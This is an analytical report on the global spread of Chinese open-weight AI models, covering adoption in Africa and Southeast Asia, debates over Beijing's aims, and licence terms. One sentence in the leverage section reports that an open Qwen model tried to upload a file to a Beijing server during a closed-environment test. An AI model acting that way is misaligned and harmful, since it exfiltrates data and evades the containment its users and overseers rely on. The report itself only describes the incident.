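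Many people also can't reach an AI service, however cheap it is. Only a quarter of the population of sub-Saharan Africa has reliable internet access, and women there use mobile phones much less than men do. A school or clinic can keep a small open model on a laptop and use it offline, which it can't do with a closed model. CSIS adds that small models need less than a fifth of the energy that large ones do. This may be the best argument for open weights in the poorest places, and it applies more to small Qwen models than to the huge ones that make the news. But Google and other American companies also release small open models, so Qwen is not the only option.

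### Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia

The most detailed reporting on who has chosen Chinese models, and why, comes from Southeast Asia. The Wire China reports that AI Singapore, the national programme behind the Qwen-based SEA-LION model, has also adapted models from Google and Meta to the region's languages and cultures. Singapore could therefore have had a national model without Qwen, but Qwen gave it another, perhaps better, starting point and some protection if an American company stopped publishing weights.

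Alteredverse, a small independent developer in Singapore, has made the same choice. It creates virtual worlds and the AI characters in them. Its engineers prefer Claude for writing software, but they use Qwen for the characters because they think it gives them more personality than Meta's open models do. They run Qwen on the company's own servers during testing and may move it to Alibaba's cloud when the product goes public. Alvin Yap, the chief executive, estimates that using Alibaba's servers has cut the company's costs by 70% to 80%. That saving comes from both the cloud service and the free model, so it doesn't show how much open weights save on their own.

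Yap guesses that half of Singapore's AI developers test both Chinese and Western models, while the other half use only Western ones. If so, Chinese models are at most an extra option for developers there, even though Singapore has the best-known Qwen project.

In August 2025 Malaysia's deputy prime minister launched NurAI, a chatbot that Zetrix and the cooperation centre present as a joint product with DeepSeek and as "the world's first shariah-aligned AI". Zetrix drew on Islamic scholars from Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt, and hopes to sell the chatbot to government agencies that want their digital services to follow Islamic law. American labs had little reason to build such a product, and an open model made it possible for a mid-sized company to do so. DeepSeek's contribution is less clear, since Zetrix could have used the weights under the MIT licence without contacting the lab.

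The government's own plans were muddled. In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would adopt Huawei's AI chips and use DeepSeek as a "sovereign" national model. Two days later the trade ministry said the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project. Part of the difficulty, according to Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, was that a formal agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would attract the attention of American officials "in a not-so-positive way". Malaysia's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as its main partners in AI infrastructure and education, and no Chinese company.

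The most ambitious Malaysian model came from a private company. YTL AI Labs, part of a large infrastructure group, trained its own family of models, Ilmu, on what its chief executive, Foong Chee Mun, calls the largest cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips outside America. Foong says that YTL learned from Chinese labs, which share their research. YTL therefore benefited from Chinese openness without having to adopt a Chinese model, but it could already afford one of the most expensive computers in the region.

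Indonesia should be the best test of whether open models help developing countries, because it has a huge population, little public money for AI and an eager audience. Christian Guntur Lebang of the Jakarta think tank Lab45 says Indonesian developers think Claude is better but "will always pick the cheapest one". Yet Lebang estimates that fewer than 10% of the country's technology companies use AI.

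Chinese companies have tried to change this. Alibaba offered free Qwen training and credits to Damar Juniarto, a former university lecturer who runs an AI research institute. It said the sessions were only for university staff and researchers. Paratekno, a company that sells Huawei's cloud services, has signed up 60 to 80 clients, ten of which have shown interest in AI models. An employee of another Chinese technology group compared its efforts in Indonesia to "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot". Juniarto has worked with students at ten Indonesian universities and found none who used Qwen or DeepSeek every day. They used ChatGPT, mostly for simple tasks.

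Price can't explain these results, since the weights are free and Alibaba was giving away the training. Indonesia lacks engineers, clear rules and public funds. President Prabowo Subianto's free school meals programme could cost up to 1.2 trillion rupiah a day. At that rate, ten days of meals would cost about as much as the national research agency, which is responsible for a planned AI supercomputer centre, spends in a year. The meals may well be the better use of the money, but a government with these shortages will not adapt Qwen to Javanese on any scale soon.

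These cases don't show how well the models work in local languages, which a farmer or student would most want to know. The Wire China gives no test scores in Malay, Indonesian or Tamil for SEA-LION, NurAI or Ilmu, and Xinhua's report on Kenyan developers gives none for Swahili. Qwen3 may answer fluently or clumsily in a language it officially supports. In a useful test, native speakers would mark answers to the same questions from the original Qwen, a version adapted to the language, an adapted Google model and a leading closed model. If the adapted Qwen beat the closed model in Javanese or Hausa, the case for open weights in developing countries would be much stronger.

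### Who gains most

"Access" to AI can mean any of four abilities, which people tend to mix up, and free weights help far more with some than with others.

| Ability | What it takes | What free Chinese weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model | A phone, electricity and an internet connection | Little, since free chatbots already exist |
| Running a model | A laptop for a small one, several servers for the largest | A great deal, since a closed model never leaves its maker's or a partner's servers |
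| Adapting a model | An engineer, good examples in the local language and a rented chip | The most, since the developer starts with a model that cost millions to train |
| Building a model | Thousands of chips, vast amounts of text and experienced researchers | Some help, from published methods |

The largest savings come from adapting an existing model. CSIS argues that poor countries can skip much of the expense of training this way, since large models cost a lot to build but relatively little to adjust. The developer in Nairobi could train her 8-billion-parameter Qwen on a few thousand farming questions with one rented chip, which would cost $20 for ten hours at $2 an hour. Collecting correct answers in good Swahili would cost far more, and no Chinese lab can supply those for her. CSIS also finds that a lack of local data is a barrier in farming and disaster forecasting.

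Programmers and small companies with some skill but little money therefore gain the most. One example is Simons's team in Nairobi, which built its document search on a Chinese model. Others are Indian startups that begin with a leading American model and switch to a Chinese one to save money once the product works. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that switching can cut the cost of running a product to about a tenth, according to India's World.

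Free models make everyone better off, but they narrow the gap between countries only if people in poor countries gain more from them than people in rich ones. Airbnb also saves money by using Qwen, and it has more engineers, chips and customers than a small developer in Nairobi to help it profit from the saving. People in poor countries could gain more where the alternative was no AI at all, as in a clinic without internet access. That is less likely where users in both countries could have paid for a closed model and those in the rich country have more computers. Microsoft estimated that in early 2026, a year after DeepSeek's R1 had made strong free models famous, people in richer countries were still nearly twice as likely to use AI as those in the Global South.

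Companies that want the largest models still depend on a cloud, and in Southeast Asia it may well be a Chinese one. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent say they have 37 "availability zones" there (separate sites or groups of sites that keep running if another fails), while Google, Amazon and Microsoft report 30. Not all of the Chinese zones can run AI, according to The Wire China. A company that prefers an American cloud can usually run the same Chinese model there, and YTL can run any model it chooses on its own Nvidia chips. If Alteredverse ran Qwen on Alibaba's servers, it would pay monthly rent for the servers but nothing for the model.

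## What do outside analysts think Beijing wants from the models?

Outside analysts mostly agree that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models, and Chinese officials say so openly. The analysts disagree about why. Two committees of the US House of Representatives see a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent. Others see a hedge against American chip controls, a search for prestige, or a price war among Chinese companies that Beijing noticed and then encouraged. There is good evidence that Beijing wants the models to spread, but the argument that it plans to make other countries dependent relies much more on comparisons with Huawei, phrases from Chinese scholars, and effects that Beijing may not have intended.

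### Wide adoption

In September 2026, days before President Donald Trump was due to host Xi, Osaji argued that Washington needed to understand which AI race China was running. In Osaji's account, Beijing thinks the dominant AI power may not be the one with the best model, so it favours systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export through diplomacy. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a CSIS piece from the same week, Williams (2026) writes that the United States' bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

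Two commentaries from July suggest that Beijing wants Chinese models to be used around the world. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (FDD 2026), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, refers to an open-source strategy that prioritizes global diffusion and ease of access. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan 2026), an opinion piece in Singapore's *Straits Times*, describes the promotion of Chinese open-source models as part of the vision Xi set out in Shanghai.

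Beijing has stated these aims openly. Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that China was "willing to share indigenous technologies and innovation scenarios with the world", according to Luong. Osaji describes an earlier document, the foreign ministry's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of September 2024, as a programme to share open-weight models, expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries. If that is right, Chinese diplomats were offering open models abroad four months before DeepSeek's R1 made them famous. But Osaji also writes that China's 2017 AI plan made "open-weight sharing" a basic principle, though that plan was about open source in general and predated the language models in question. Osaji may also be overstating the place of open-weight models in the 2024 plan.

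Osaji also cites as evidence the price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which cost about $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A low price helps a model spread, but Moonshot set it, and a young company with a strong rival would want to charge less whatever Beijing wanted.

A government can want foreign users for many reasons, including pride, profit and power over those users. The other four aims that analysts attribute to Beijing are possible explanations of why it wants them.

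### Dependence

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) describes two kinds of risk from Chinese AI. One is the Communist Party's direct use of AI systems. The other is the spread of Chinese systems through open weights, compressed copies and low prices, which CNAS argues will create dependence and give the party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

That claim is about effects, and it could be true even if Beijing had never considered the matter. If it is true, a country should consider it before building its hospitals' software on Qwen. But it doesn't describe statecraft in Baldwin's sense, because it doesn't involve an attempt to influence anyone.

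Lawfare, an American site on law and security, compares the models to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of telecoms and other digital projects abroad. Countries such as Ethiopia once saw Chinese telecoms as a way to connect without political conditions, and Malaysia now describes Chinese open models as "something you can control". Lawfare finds these choices reasonable but expects their advantages to run out after an initial period. It also criticises American supporters of restrictions for never asking why countries adopt the models.

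The comparison fits some users better than others. A telecoms network needs spare parts and engineers from the company that built it, while the developer in Nairobi can keep running her copy of Qwen without any help from Alibaba. A Jakarta company that runs Qwen on Huawei's cloud is closer to the Ethiopian case, but it depends on the cloud service rather than the model.

Kotasthane and colleagues set a stricter test for dependence, which is whether switching would require so much rewritten code, retraining and new hardware that a customer would stay even after the supply of free models ended. In August 2026 they judged that customers had not reached that point and would take another 12 to 18 months to do so at current rates of growth. They don't treat Qwen's 200,000 derivatives as proof of dependence, because a developer who has adapted one free model can usually adapt another.

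There is some reason to expect that foreign users will later become dependent, at least on Chinese clouds, but much less evidence that Beijing is aiming for this. The Chinese AI policies that these analysts cite promote openness, cooperation and prominent projects, and don't list locking in foreign users as a goal.

### Technical standards

Luong worries that developers everywhere could come to build on Chinese models by default, and that China would then shape the architecture, data formats and security of AI systems abroad.

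This has already happened to some extent with architecture. DeepSeek's R1 helped popularise two techniques that it did not invent. One is mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word, making it cheaper to run. The other is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Both are now standard in leading models, including American ones. But an engineer at Google can use either without asking anyone in China, so Beijing cannot withhold them.

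Formal standards could give Beijing more influence. Luong points to a framework for AI standards that China's internet regulator issued in September 2025, which emphasizes the risks of open-source models. Luong expects China's domestic standards to matter more abroad as its models spread. This is plausible, since a lab that has to meet Chinese rules may not make a separate model for foreign users. WAICO, which has a remit to align technical standards, is better evidence than any of the models that Beijing wants this kind of influence.

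Luong also writes that China has a long record of using open technology to make the world depend on it. The examples in the paper's appendix do not support this very well, because they were attempts to make China less dependent on America. The state paid for Red Flag Linux in the early 2000s to replace Microsoft Windows. Chinese organisations promoted Gitee as an alternative to the American code-sharing site GitHub, and Huawei contributed to OpenHarmony to displace Google's Android. Even now, developers abroad usually get Chinese models from Hugging Face, which is American.

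### American revenue

A free model can hurt companies that sell access to a closed one. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. The owner of a closed model also has to recover its training costs. According to Luong, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

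*The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, estimates that Chinese models offer roughly 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost, and concludes that they are starting to challenge the business logic of OpenAI and Anthropic. Kotasthane and colleagues treat challenging those businesses as one of China's possible motives, arguing that a rival doesn't need a better product if it can stop the leader from charging for its own.

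The effect is probably real but limited. Kotasthane and colleagues accept that businesses still pay a premium for the best American models. They also cite Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which reports that profits are moving from models to the software around them that controls what a model can see, remember and do. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought that software in-house. Customers have to trust it with their passwords, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage abroad.

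Writing about Meta's decision to publish Llama, the investor and writer Kevin Xu described open source in 2023 as a "defensive business lever" that could take away competitors' advantages. Moonshot could have the same reason for undercutting OpenAI without any plan in Beijing, just as Meta could without one in Washington. Falling prices also hurt Chinese labs, whose own APIs compete with those of everyone else who hosts their weights. Beijing may well enjoy the discomfort of American companies, but neither Brookings nor the Takshashila paper cites a Chinese official who gives it as a goal.

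### A hedge against chip controls

Cheung and Wang call China's support for open weights "a deliberate response to constraints", mainly the shortage of advanced chips, which matters less when users run the models on hardware that Chinese labs don't have to supply. An analyst told Scientific American that chip limits do not fully explain why Chinese labs publish weights, but make doing so more attractive, because a company like Moonshot can gain influence through widespread use even when it lacks the hardware to serve everyone itself.

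This theory doesn't fully explain the labs' own decisions, since several were short of chips but kept their models closed until R1. It better explains why the state came to like what the labs were doing. In 2025, Wu Yanjun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software summed up DeepSeek's approach as "compensating hardware with software, acquiring users through open source, and ecosystem priority". The first item is explicitly the hedge that the theory describes.

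The House committees also use the word "deliberate", but to describe a different aim. A government that supports open weights because America has cut off its supply of chips is trying to protect itself. It could do that without caring what Kenya or Indonesia does, and would want foreign users mainly for the help and business they bring.

### The two loops

Luong's March 2026 paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission offers the most developed argument about how openness could benefit China. It describes two self-reinforcing processes.

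The first takes place online:

1. A Chinese lab publishes a model's weights and charges little for its API.
2. Developers adopt the model because it is cheap and they can change it.
3. Some of them improve it or adapt it to a special task, and publish the result.
4. Chinese labs build on what they find, which saves them the cost of starting again.
5. Their next models are better and attract more developers.

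The second takes place in factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer can afford to use an open model on its production line. The work generates data that nobody could collect from the internet, such as thousands of images of faulty parts. This data improves the model, which can then take on more of the work. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where data from high-definition cameras helped AI improve quality inspection. Repair rates for equipment fell by 20%, which saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year.

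Small models connect the two loops. An inspection camera needs only a small vision model trained on pictures from its production line, not a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the first loop produces many suitable models to start from. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as the largest. American export controls are meant to slow the training of very large models, so they hardly affect a factory that adapts a small one. Luong's main warning to Congress is that China could build a lasting lead this way even if the controls work.

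The second loop makes sense in principle, and China has more factories to run it in than any other country, but there is little evidence that it is already running. The Guangdong factory saved a modest amount of money with its own data, and Luong does not report that Alibaba or DeepSeek received any of that data for their next models. A manufacturer might prefer to keep such data from competitors. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in People's Daily in April 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". The government has set up a National Data Administration and lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, partly to fix this.

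Luong does not claim that Beijing designed all this from the start. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the phrase "a coherent doctrine" to Luong's paper, but it does not appear in the main text, so Luong is less inconsistent about Beijing's motives than their quotation suggests.

### What comes back to China from a foreign user

The first loop depends on developers publishing their improvements (step 3), but many have no reason to. What a Chinese lab gets back depends on how the foreign firm uses the model.

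| What the foreign firm does | What the Chinese lab gets |
|---|---|
| Adapts the weights and keeps the result private | No data, fee or improved model. Perhaps a bug report and a better reputation |
| Publishes its adapted weights | A model to study and reuse, which American labs can study too |
| Runs the model on the lab's own cloud | Rent, and a customer who may buy other things |
| Uses the lab's API | Fees, and the questions the firm sends |

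Suppose the developer in Nairobi spends six months collecting farmers' questions and correct answers in Swahili, then trains her Qwen model on them. If she keeps the data and the trained model to herself, Alibaba learns nothing about Swahili or maize. If she publishes the new weights, Alibaba can test them and perhaps use them to produce Swahili answers for its next model, and so can Google. Neither company gets her original data unless she publishes that too.

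Airbnb's customer service records also stay with Airbnb when it runs Qwen itself. Luong's figure of more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives covers only models uploaded to Hugging Face, so it is a fair measure of what users share back, but it largely omits the commercial products that worry Washington most. A company that has built something valuable on a Chinese model is unlikely to share it, so success with American businesses may add little to the loop.

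The best examples of improvement in Luong's paper are Chinese. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model to imitate R1 and reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini, and ByteDance built its video-captioning model on Qwen. The first loop therefore seems to work well inside China, where labs watch each other closely, and the second takes place there by definition.

Luong also thinks the exchange is unfair because Chinese models gain from contributions worldwide while Chinese law restricts what data can leave China. That complaint is reasonable for contributions people publish, but it doesn't apply to private use, which sends nothing to China.

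One clear benefit of foreign popularity is fame. Luong notes that widely downloaded models help new labs hire, raise money and find customers, and that MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading. But this benefits MiniMax and its shareholders more than the Chinese state. The two loops explain well why Beijing would want Chinese companies to use open models, but they give it only a modest reason to care whether people in countries such as Kenya use them.

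### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its fourth finding is the plainest official American statement of the planned-dependence account. The committees describe publishing weights as "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by government money and policy, and say China has started to profit from it.

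During their seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They read the companies' internal evaluations of the models, received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and academics. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

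These methods are good for finding out why American companies choose Chinese models, and the committees' answer, that the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, is believable. But the methods are poorly suited to finding out what Beijing wants. DoorDash's files can show why the company picked a model, but not why the State Council likes open source. The report's classified annex may contain better evidence of Beijing's intent, but the public cannot assess it.

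The two chairmen, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, are Republicans and wrote the foreword in their own names. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), has a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". The chairmen had a view before they started. In April the House Committee on Homeland Security announced an inquiry into the national security risks "posed by" Chinese models, which assumed that such risks existed. Starting with a view is normal for Congress and doesn't make the findings wrong. The leading AI developers they consulted also have a commercial interest in the findings, because several sell the closed models that Chinese ones undercut.

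In the foreword, the chairmen cite several pieces of evidence to argue that the strategy is deliberate. One is the State Council's call for "international influence", though the original applies that phrase to projects and tools rather than the whole ecosystem. Another is that Chinese labs run at a loss with state help. But companies in many countries sell at a loss to win customers, so the losses don't show a plan to create dependence unless something else links them to foreign policy.

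The chairmen also point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The licences show that labs want to be paid, but any company with a successful free product would probably do the same, and the money would go to the company. The reported restrictions are harder to reconcile with a plan to build dependence. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that if Beijing cut off foreign users before they were locked in, those users would move to other open models and Chinese cloud companies would lose the most. A government with such a plan would therefore have good reason to wait.

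The foreword relies most on a comparison with Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural American phone companies kept buying their equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen say something similar happened with drons from the Chinese company DJI. Both cases show that cheap technology can be expensive to remove. But they concern the habits of American buyers, who can become dependent on a supplier whether or not its government intended it. By the chairmen's estimate, replacing an AI model can take months of work, while removing Huawei's equipment took years. Their argument that models are harder to trace is stronger, since anyone can adapt one, rename it and put it in another product.

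### What Chinese scholars' words can show

The committees say China combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" so that other countries will come to depend on its technology permanently. As evidence, they quote researchers at a state academy, who used both phrases.

The foreword does not name the researchers, the academy or the publication. It quotes the researchers on exports and binding, but the most important words, the purpose "to create lasting dependence", are the committees' own. They may be a fair summary of what the researchers went on to say. However, "stickiness" is ordinary business jargon, in Chinese as in English, for customers' tendency to come back, and both quoted phrases could also describe a supermarket's loyalty scheme. Without the surrounding text, it is also unclear whether the researchers were recommending a policy to the government,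 explaining an existing one, or describing how companies like Alibaba make money.

Wu's remark about "acquiring users through open source" comes from a 2025 special issue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Bulletin*, and it describes a company, DeepSeek, rather than the government. In the same issue, Long Yuntao and colleagues praised DeepSeek for raising China's "international influence" and called for a national open-source AI ecosystem. Kotasthane and colleagues consider that paper the closest thing to an official Chinese statement of the prestige motive. But its title begins with "Suggestions", so it is probably recommending a policy rather than describing one the government already follows.

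*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, is close to the leadership. chinapolicy, a newsletter on Chinese policy, has collected the journal's articles on the subject. In February 2025 Gao Wen, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that DeepSeek became popular because developers could adapt its models to special purposes without paying the full cost of training. In May 2026 a report by the journal's economics editors and a research institute called open source a way to "concentrate collective force", which spreads costs and raises total output. Both arguments are about efficiency, and neither depends on foreigners downloading Chinese models.

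In 2019 *Qiushi* also published a warning by Zhao Guangli, a science reporter, about China's reliance on PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free programming tools from Facebook and Google on which much of the world's AI runs. The article makes it likely that officials have noticed that other countries could come to rely on free Chinese technology in the same way, though it doesn't show that Beijing wants this.

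Scholars at state institutions advise officials but do not speak for them. They also write to win funding, and sometimes to make an existing policy sound grander than it is. Their writing is evidence of which ideas are respectable in Beijing, and the idea that open source wins users and influence is clearly one of them. It would be more reasonable to read that writing as state intent if an official document later adopted the same language or the state funded the idea.

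### Soft power, competition or no settled plan

Webster, one of the more sceptical analysts, suggests that China may gain goodwill, exposure and perhaps some revenue from open models. This is close to what political scientists call soft power, the ability to get what one wants through attraction rather than threats or payment. Kotasthane and colleagues think the world's admiration for R1 delayed any move by Beijing to restrict the weights.

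On this account, Beijing may still care about the models, since soft power is an aim of statecraft, though the benefit is more modest. A Kenyan programmer who admires DeepSeek may think a little better of China, but that gives Beijing no way to punish her if she changes her mind.

A second group of explanations doesn't involve foreign policy. One explanation in the Takshashila paper is that cheap state capital and official enthusiasm drew hundreds of companies into AI, in what the Chinese press called the "Hundred Model War". They cut prices until many models were free, because a lab that charged would lose its users to free rivals. Joe Tsai of Alibaba has described engineers who cancelled their holidays after DeepSeek's success and slept on the office floor until they had a competitive model. Kotasthane and colleagues compare this to the solar panel and electric car industries, where Chinese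 companies built far more capacity than China needed and became the world's default suppliers.

The state supplied the cheap money, but it wasn't aiming at foreigners. That may not console an American lab that loses customers, just as it didn't console American makers of solar panels. But it does affect what to expect next, because companies in a price war will stop giving models away once enough of their rivals have gone bankrupt, regardless of what would suit China's diplomats.

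American Affairs, an American policy journal, suggests that Chinese leaders may be sincere, and possibly correct, in saying that most of AI's benefits will come from using it widely in factories, hospitals and offices. American readers tend instead to see the emphasis on open source and applications as a consolation prize for a country that cannot reach the frontier. If Chinese leaders are sincere, Beijing supports open models mainly because they help Chinese businesses, and foreign use is a secondary benefit. The AI+ plan also covers international cooperation, but its numerical targets are for adoption at home, which fits this interpretation better than it fits a plan for influence abroad.

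American policy is similar. As Luong notes, the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan treats open models as critical to American leadership in innovation, and politicians in Washington have embraced them as a tool in the global competition over AI. Few Americans would call that an attempt to make countries such as Kenya dependent, and a government can promote its country's technology with little aim beyond making it popular.

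Beijing may also be undecided. chinapolicy argues that Beijing is now trying to govern an open-source movement that succeeded because it was international and lightly governed, so the new controls could damage the movement. According to FDD, Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models because of their growing hacking abilities. Ten days later, Xi urged the world to share in a Shanghai appearance. The officials behind these two positions may have disagreed. Or Beijing may want foreigners to have most Chinese models but not the strongest, which is Tan's interpretation.

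## What leverage does China keep over users who have already downloaded a model?

China keeps almost no leverage over someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. It has much more over people who use the same model through a Chinese company's servers, and some over the cloud companies that host the largest models. A Chinese lab can also withhold its next model from everyone, but this threat is weak while rival labs keep publishing theirs.

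### What a lab can still reach

Alibaba can't read the questions that a developer in Nairobi sends to her own copy of Qwen, and it can't switch the copy off. The same goes for Moonshot and anyone with enough computing power to run Kimi K3.

The protection is weaker if the user gives the model internet access. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the AI company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed-off environment. A download can also include program code. One set of instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page tells users to let their computers run code that comes with the weights. An administrator can read that code first and can block all outgoing connections.

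A customer of a Chinese API has no such protection, and the lab can raise the price at any time. On 13 August DeepSeek published a new version of V4-Pro under the MIT licence and raised the API's peak-hour price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (Zhou Yixiao, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. People who ran the weights themselves paid no more. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026, and use of the API still grew by 400%. Much of that growth probably came from new customers, but it suggests that a lab with a good model can charge more without driving most usage away.

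Many users of the largest models choose a third arrangement, in which a company outside China hosts the model. Microsoft's customers have been able to use Kimi K3 through the American host Fireworks since July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from Tencent's technology news service, reports at least ten outside providers. Many run the weights on their own chips, but a reseller may forward each question to Moonshot, so a customer has reason to ask whether its provider runs the model itself.

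Moonshot can't switch off a host's copy of K3 either, but under the licence it can demand a contract from the host.

### What the licences require

The table covers models from 2026. "Hosts" are companies that sell access to a model. The revenue limits for Kimi, Qwen and GLM include revenue from a company's affiliates.

| Model | Who needs permission for commercial use |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash (MIT) | Nobody |
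| Qwen4-35B-A3B (Apache 2.0) | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts with revenue above $10 billion a year |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and makers of "AI work assistants" with revenue above $50 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Hosts and makers of "AI work assistants", whatever their revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with revenue above $20 million a year |
| MiniMax M3 | Makers of any commercial product that earns more than $20 million a year |

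Kimi K3's limit counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. Zhou notes that a large cloud company therefore needs an agreement before its first sale, while a startup that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models does not. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Some specialists are below it, including SiliconFlow, China's largest independent host, which had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025.

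The K3 licence exempts internal use, and it doesn't count a finished product that has the model built into specific features as hosting. The developer in Nairobi could therefore build her farmers' chatbot on K3 without asking Moonshot, and a ministry could give K3 to its own staff. A national telecoms company that hosted K3 for local startups would probably need a contract. Some governments want a shared national service like this so that they depend less on foreign companies.

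Alibaba uses different terms for different models. Qwen's Community License 1.0, which covers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, requires hosts and anyone whose product is mainly an assistant for coding or office work to get permission. It lists Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples of such products, and Zhou concludes that Alibaba doesn't want competitors to build rivals to them on its best weights for free. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the requirement applies to Qwen3.8-Max only above $50 million. But anyone may use Qwen4-35B-A3B commercially, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Alibaba released it on 4 December, and a compressed copy runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory (自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026)).

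Z.ai promised in June to release GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to 钛媒体's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*. Its next large model, GLM-5.3, came with a new licence that follows MIT almost word for word but adds conditions (noze's *GLM-5.3*). The most unusual condition, which Interconnects quotes, requires the largest hosts to pass a security review by Z.ai, which also decides the review's scope and method. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all large enough to need one. Because Washington has put Z.ai on its Entity List, the three companies' lawyers would have to consider what technical information they could legally show the reviewers.

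The English text of the GLM-5.3 licence doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term that is defined in Chinese law. A state-owned telecoms company might not know whether other companies owned by its government counted towards the limit. Z.ai released the newest version, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) mentions no downloadable weights, so there may be no public licence yet.

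These terms are stricter than those of 2025, when Kimi K2's licence required only a credit in very large products, but they are closer to earlier practice. A 2024 Qwen licence preserved by ScanCode LicenseDB required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request permission, and Z.ai's predecessor limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research. The labs loosened their terms while they were competing for users, and some tightened them again once they had flagship models that hosts could make money from.

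So far the labs have used the new terms to ask for money. In late August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about a share of up to 30% of their revenue from K3. China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) explains why the definition of revenue matters. If a customer spends $100 on K3, a 30% share of the full amount gives Moonshot $30, but it gets only $12 if the host first deducts, say, $60 for chips and bandwidth. The companies also have to agree on what usage data Moonshot will receive, so a contract could restore some of the information about its users that the lab lost by publishing the weights.

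Beijing could also try to pressure labs into writing licences that exclude countries that have angered it. The licence for MiniMax's video model H3 already excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea, though MiniMax's reasons were a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios and unsettled regulation, not foreign policy.

The threat would be weak against a government or company willing to ignore it. Moonshot would have to find the offending copy and sue, often in the courts of the country it had just excluded. New terms would also apply only to new models. Neither the K3 licence nor the Qwen Community License has a clause that lets the lab recall the weights, and Apache 2.0's copyright permission is irrevocable. Customers of large, law-abiding hosts are the most exposed, because a host might drop a model rather than fight over it.

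### The next model

Developers can withhold future versions without filing a lawsuit. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, but kept those of its successor, Qwen4-Max, closed in November. The company plans to publish only the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

A lab can also make the downloadable version of a model less capable than the one it hosts. According to Qwen's page for the model, the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while the version on Alibaba's servers also reads images and comes with built-in tools. A ministry using the downloaded version must either send scanned forms to Alibaba or add another model to read them. Companies that host the models can pay for better terms. DigitalOcean's chief executive told Reuters that its commercial agreement with Moonshot included early access to Moonshot's next model.

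How much a user loses by missing one generation depends on what they use the model for. From Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's score rose from 21.6 to 56.6 on DeepSWE, a test of difficult programming, but only from 92.4 to 92.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A software company would badly want the newer model, but an office that uses Qwen to answer questions about pension rules might not notice the difference.

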